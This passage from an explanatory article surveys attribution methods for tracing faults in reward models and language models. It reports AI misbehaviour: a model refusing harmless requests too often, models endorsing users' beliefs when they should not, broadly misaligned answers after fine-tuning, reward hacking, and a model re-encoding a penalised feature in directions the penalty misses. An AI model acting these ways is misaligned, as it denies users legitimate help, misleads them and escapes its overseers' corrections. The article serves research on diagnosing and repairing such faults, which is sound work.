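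Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of the repetition by training another network to predict the Shapley values and updating it as the agent's behaviour changes. Their method explains an agent's actions by what it observes and would need adapting to spans of text. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, instead use the gradient of the reward to estimate how the reward would change if a meaningless token replaced each token in turn. A small mathematics model trained on these estimates scored 11.5% higher on a competition test than one trained on a single reward for the outcome. This method needs much less computation than SCAR, but it ignores how a token's effect depends on which other tokens are present.

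Larger spans also reduce the computation needed, but the choice of span can change the attributions. Suppose the warning "Never mix bleach with ammonia" scores 4. Without "Never", it becomes dangerous advice and scores −8, while "Never" on its own scores 0. As a single span, the warning gets an attribution of 4. If "Never" is a separate span, it gets (0 + 12)/2 = 6, and "mix bleach with ammonia" gets (−8 + 4)/2 = −2. An inspector might then conclude that the reward model penalises mentioning the danger.

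Some unwanted traits are spread across a whole answer. If a reward model favours long answers, every sentence adds a little to the score and none stands out. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with attributions based on internal features. These attributions picked out suspicious phrases that the researchers inserted into answers, but when a paraphrase changed an answer's score, they were spread over many tokens.

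Deleting words also produces text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, so its scores may mean little. SCAR fills the gaps with blanks, while other methods insert a mask symbol. Cao and colleagues say that one would ideally let the language model fill each gap in several ways and average the scores. This resembles the conditional treatment of unknown features and would keep the text natural, but the model would have to write new text for every group of spans. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of how researchers explain language models and make them safer, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) also warn that methods of this kind can require a lot of computation and that unnatural inputs can make their explanations unfaithful.

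Dividing the score does not help if a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. Deleting the working does not change the score, so the final answer gets the whole score and the model still receives a single reward at the end.

### Attributing behaviour to features inside the model

Researchers can look for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of removing words. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

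In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published by OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used such features to look for the causes of unwanted answers. Resetting each feature to its average value and running the model again would show how much it contributed, but they typically work with two million features. They estimated the effect from a gradient instead:

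$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

Here a is the vector of activations at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, and dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The gradient of the loss with respect to the activations is g, and the loss is lower when the model assigns an answer a higher probability. The attribution is large if a feature is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

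Suppose a feature has an activity of 3, an average activity of 1 and a slope of −0.2. Its attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4 and make the answer about a third less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated this attribution for an unwanted answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, and took the difference. If the attribution is 0.4 for the unwanted answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one, the difference is 0.3. They then averaged the differences over tokens and over many pairs of answers.

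In a linear model, this formula gives the same result as SHAP with the independent treatment. The two differ when features interact, because SHAP averages a feature's effect over many groups of other features, while this method estimates the effect of changing one feature with all the others in place. If either of two features is enough to cause an unwanted answer, resetting one changes nothing, so both may get an attribution near zero. The Shapley value would give each half the effect. This method's attributions also may not add up to the total effect, but it needs only one gradient to estimate the effects of all the features on an answer.

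The estimate is poor if the slope changes much between a feature's actual activity and its average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest integrated gradients for such cases, but they used the simple formula and tested the results separately.

### A feature behind two kinds of bad answer

In the first of two case studies, OpenAI had trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model had begun to behave badly on other subjects too. The researchers compared 35 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and the researchers compared 148 pairs. In each case they selected the 100 features whose attributions differed most.

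They tested these features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They tried to suppress the unwanted behaviour in the faulty model and to cause it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the answers. For comparison, they tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

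The same feature ranked first in both studies. It responded to heated political writing and was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The 53% increase may partly reflect the crudeness of steering, since the steered answers were aggressive and often violent in tone, and a grader would mark such answers as bad whatever had caused the original fault. Suppressing features in the faulty model is closer to a repair, and suppressing many of the selected features reduced the bad behaviour.

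Steering is a behavioural test, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing used it to confirm causes. They do not report retraining either model or checking whether steering made ordinary answers worse.

### How often a diagnosis becomes a repair

Lee and colleagues list nearly 70 works in which interpretability methods for language models led to a safety technique or a practical tool. Their appendix adds about 50 more that nobody had yet used for either. They chose papers to show the variety of the field and counted both repairs and tools for displaying attributions, so these numbers do not give a success rate.

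Only a few of the repairs came from findings about input words. The survey cites three papers that use Shapley values to measure how words influence a language model, but its tables include only one, a 2024 study by Mohammadi identifying words that trigger biased decisions. That study is among the works not yet put to use.

Most of the repairs steer the model's activations or edit parts of the model directly. Retraining after a diagnosis is much rarer. Lee and colleagues found cases where researchers removed harmful training examples and retrained, but only with small models that do not generate text and for problems unrelated to safety.

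In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the reward repair described above. They studied reward hacking in Llama-2-7B, including a version that refused harmless requests too often. They trained a network to distinguish answers written before RLHF from those written after it, which gave them an approximate copy of the reward RLHF had used. A sparse autoencoder then split this reward into features, each with a fixed weight.

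To find the features responsible, they collected known examples of reward hacking and compared each feature's average contribution there, H̄ᵢ, with its usual mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ:

$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Beigi and colleagues flagged a feature if it raised the reward on these examples and Hᵢ was above 2. They did not use SHAP, but because the split reward is linear in its features, the numerator of Hᵢ equals the feature's average SHAP value on these examples, computed under the independent treatment. For excessive refusals, the method flagged 19 features, including stock phrases of refusal, hedging and appeals to safety. They then trained the language model further, either ignoring the flagged features' part of the reward or penalising it.

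| Training | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best rival method | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features ignored | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The refusal rates are good evidence that the model's behaviour improved. A comparison that removed randomly chosen features would have shown more clearly how much the diagnosis contributed. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the unwanted behaviour, so somebody has to notice the problem first.

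*HARVE* (2026) instead removes directions associated with reward hacking from the reward model's final layer, without retraining. Both approaches assume that a feature's contribution to the last layer reflects its real influence, but this may not hold. In tests with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, such linear attributions did not predict which components of two widely used reward models mattered when the researchers intervened on them.

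Retraining against an internal feature can also fail the way removing sex from the income model did. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) finds that when training penalises the direction that represents an unwanted feature, the model learns to represent the feature in directions the penalty does not cover.
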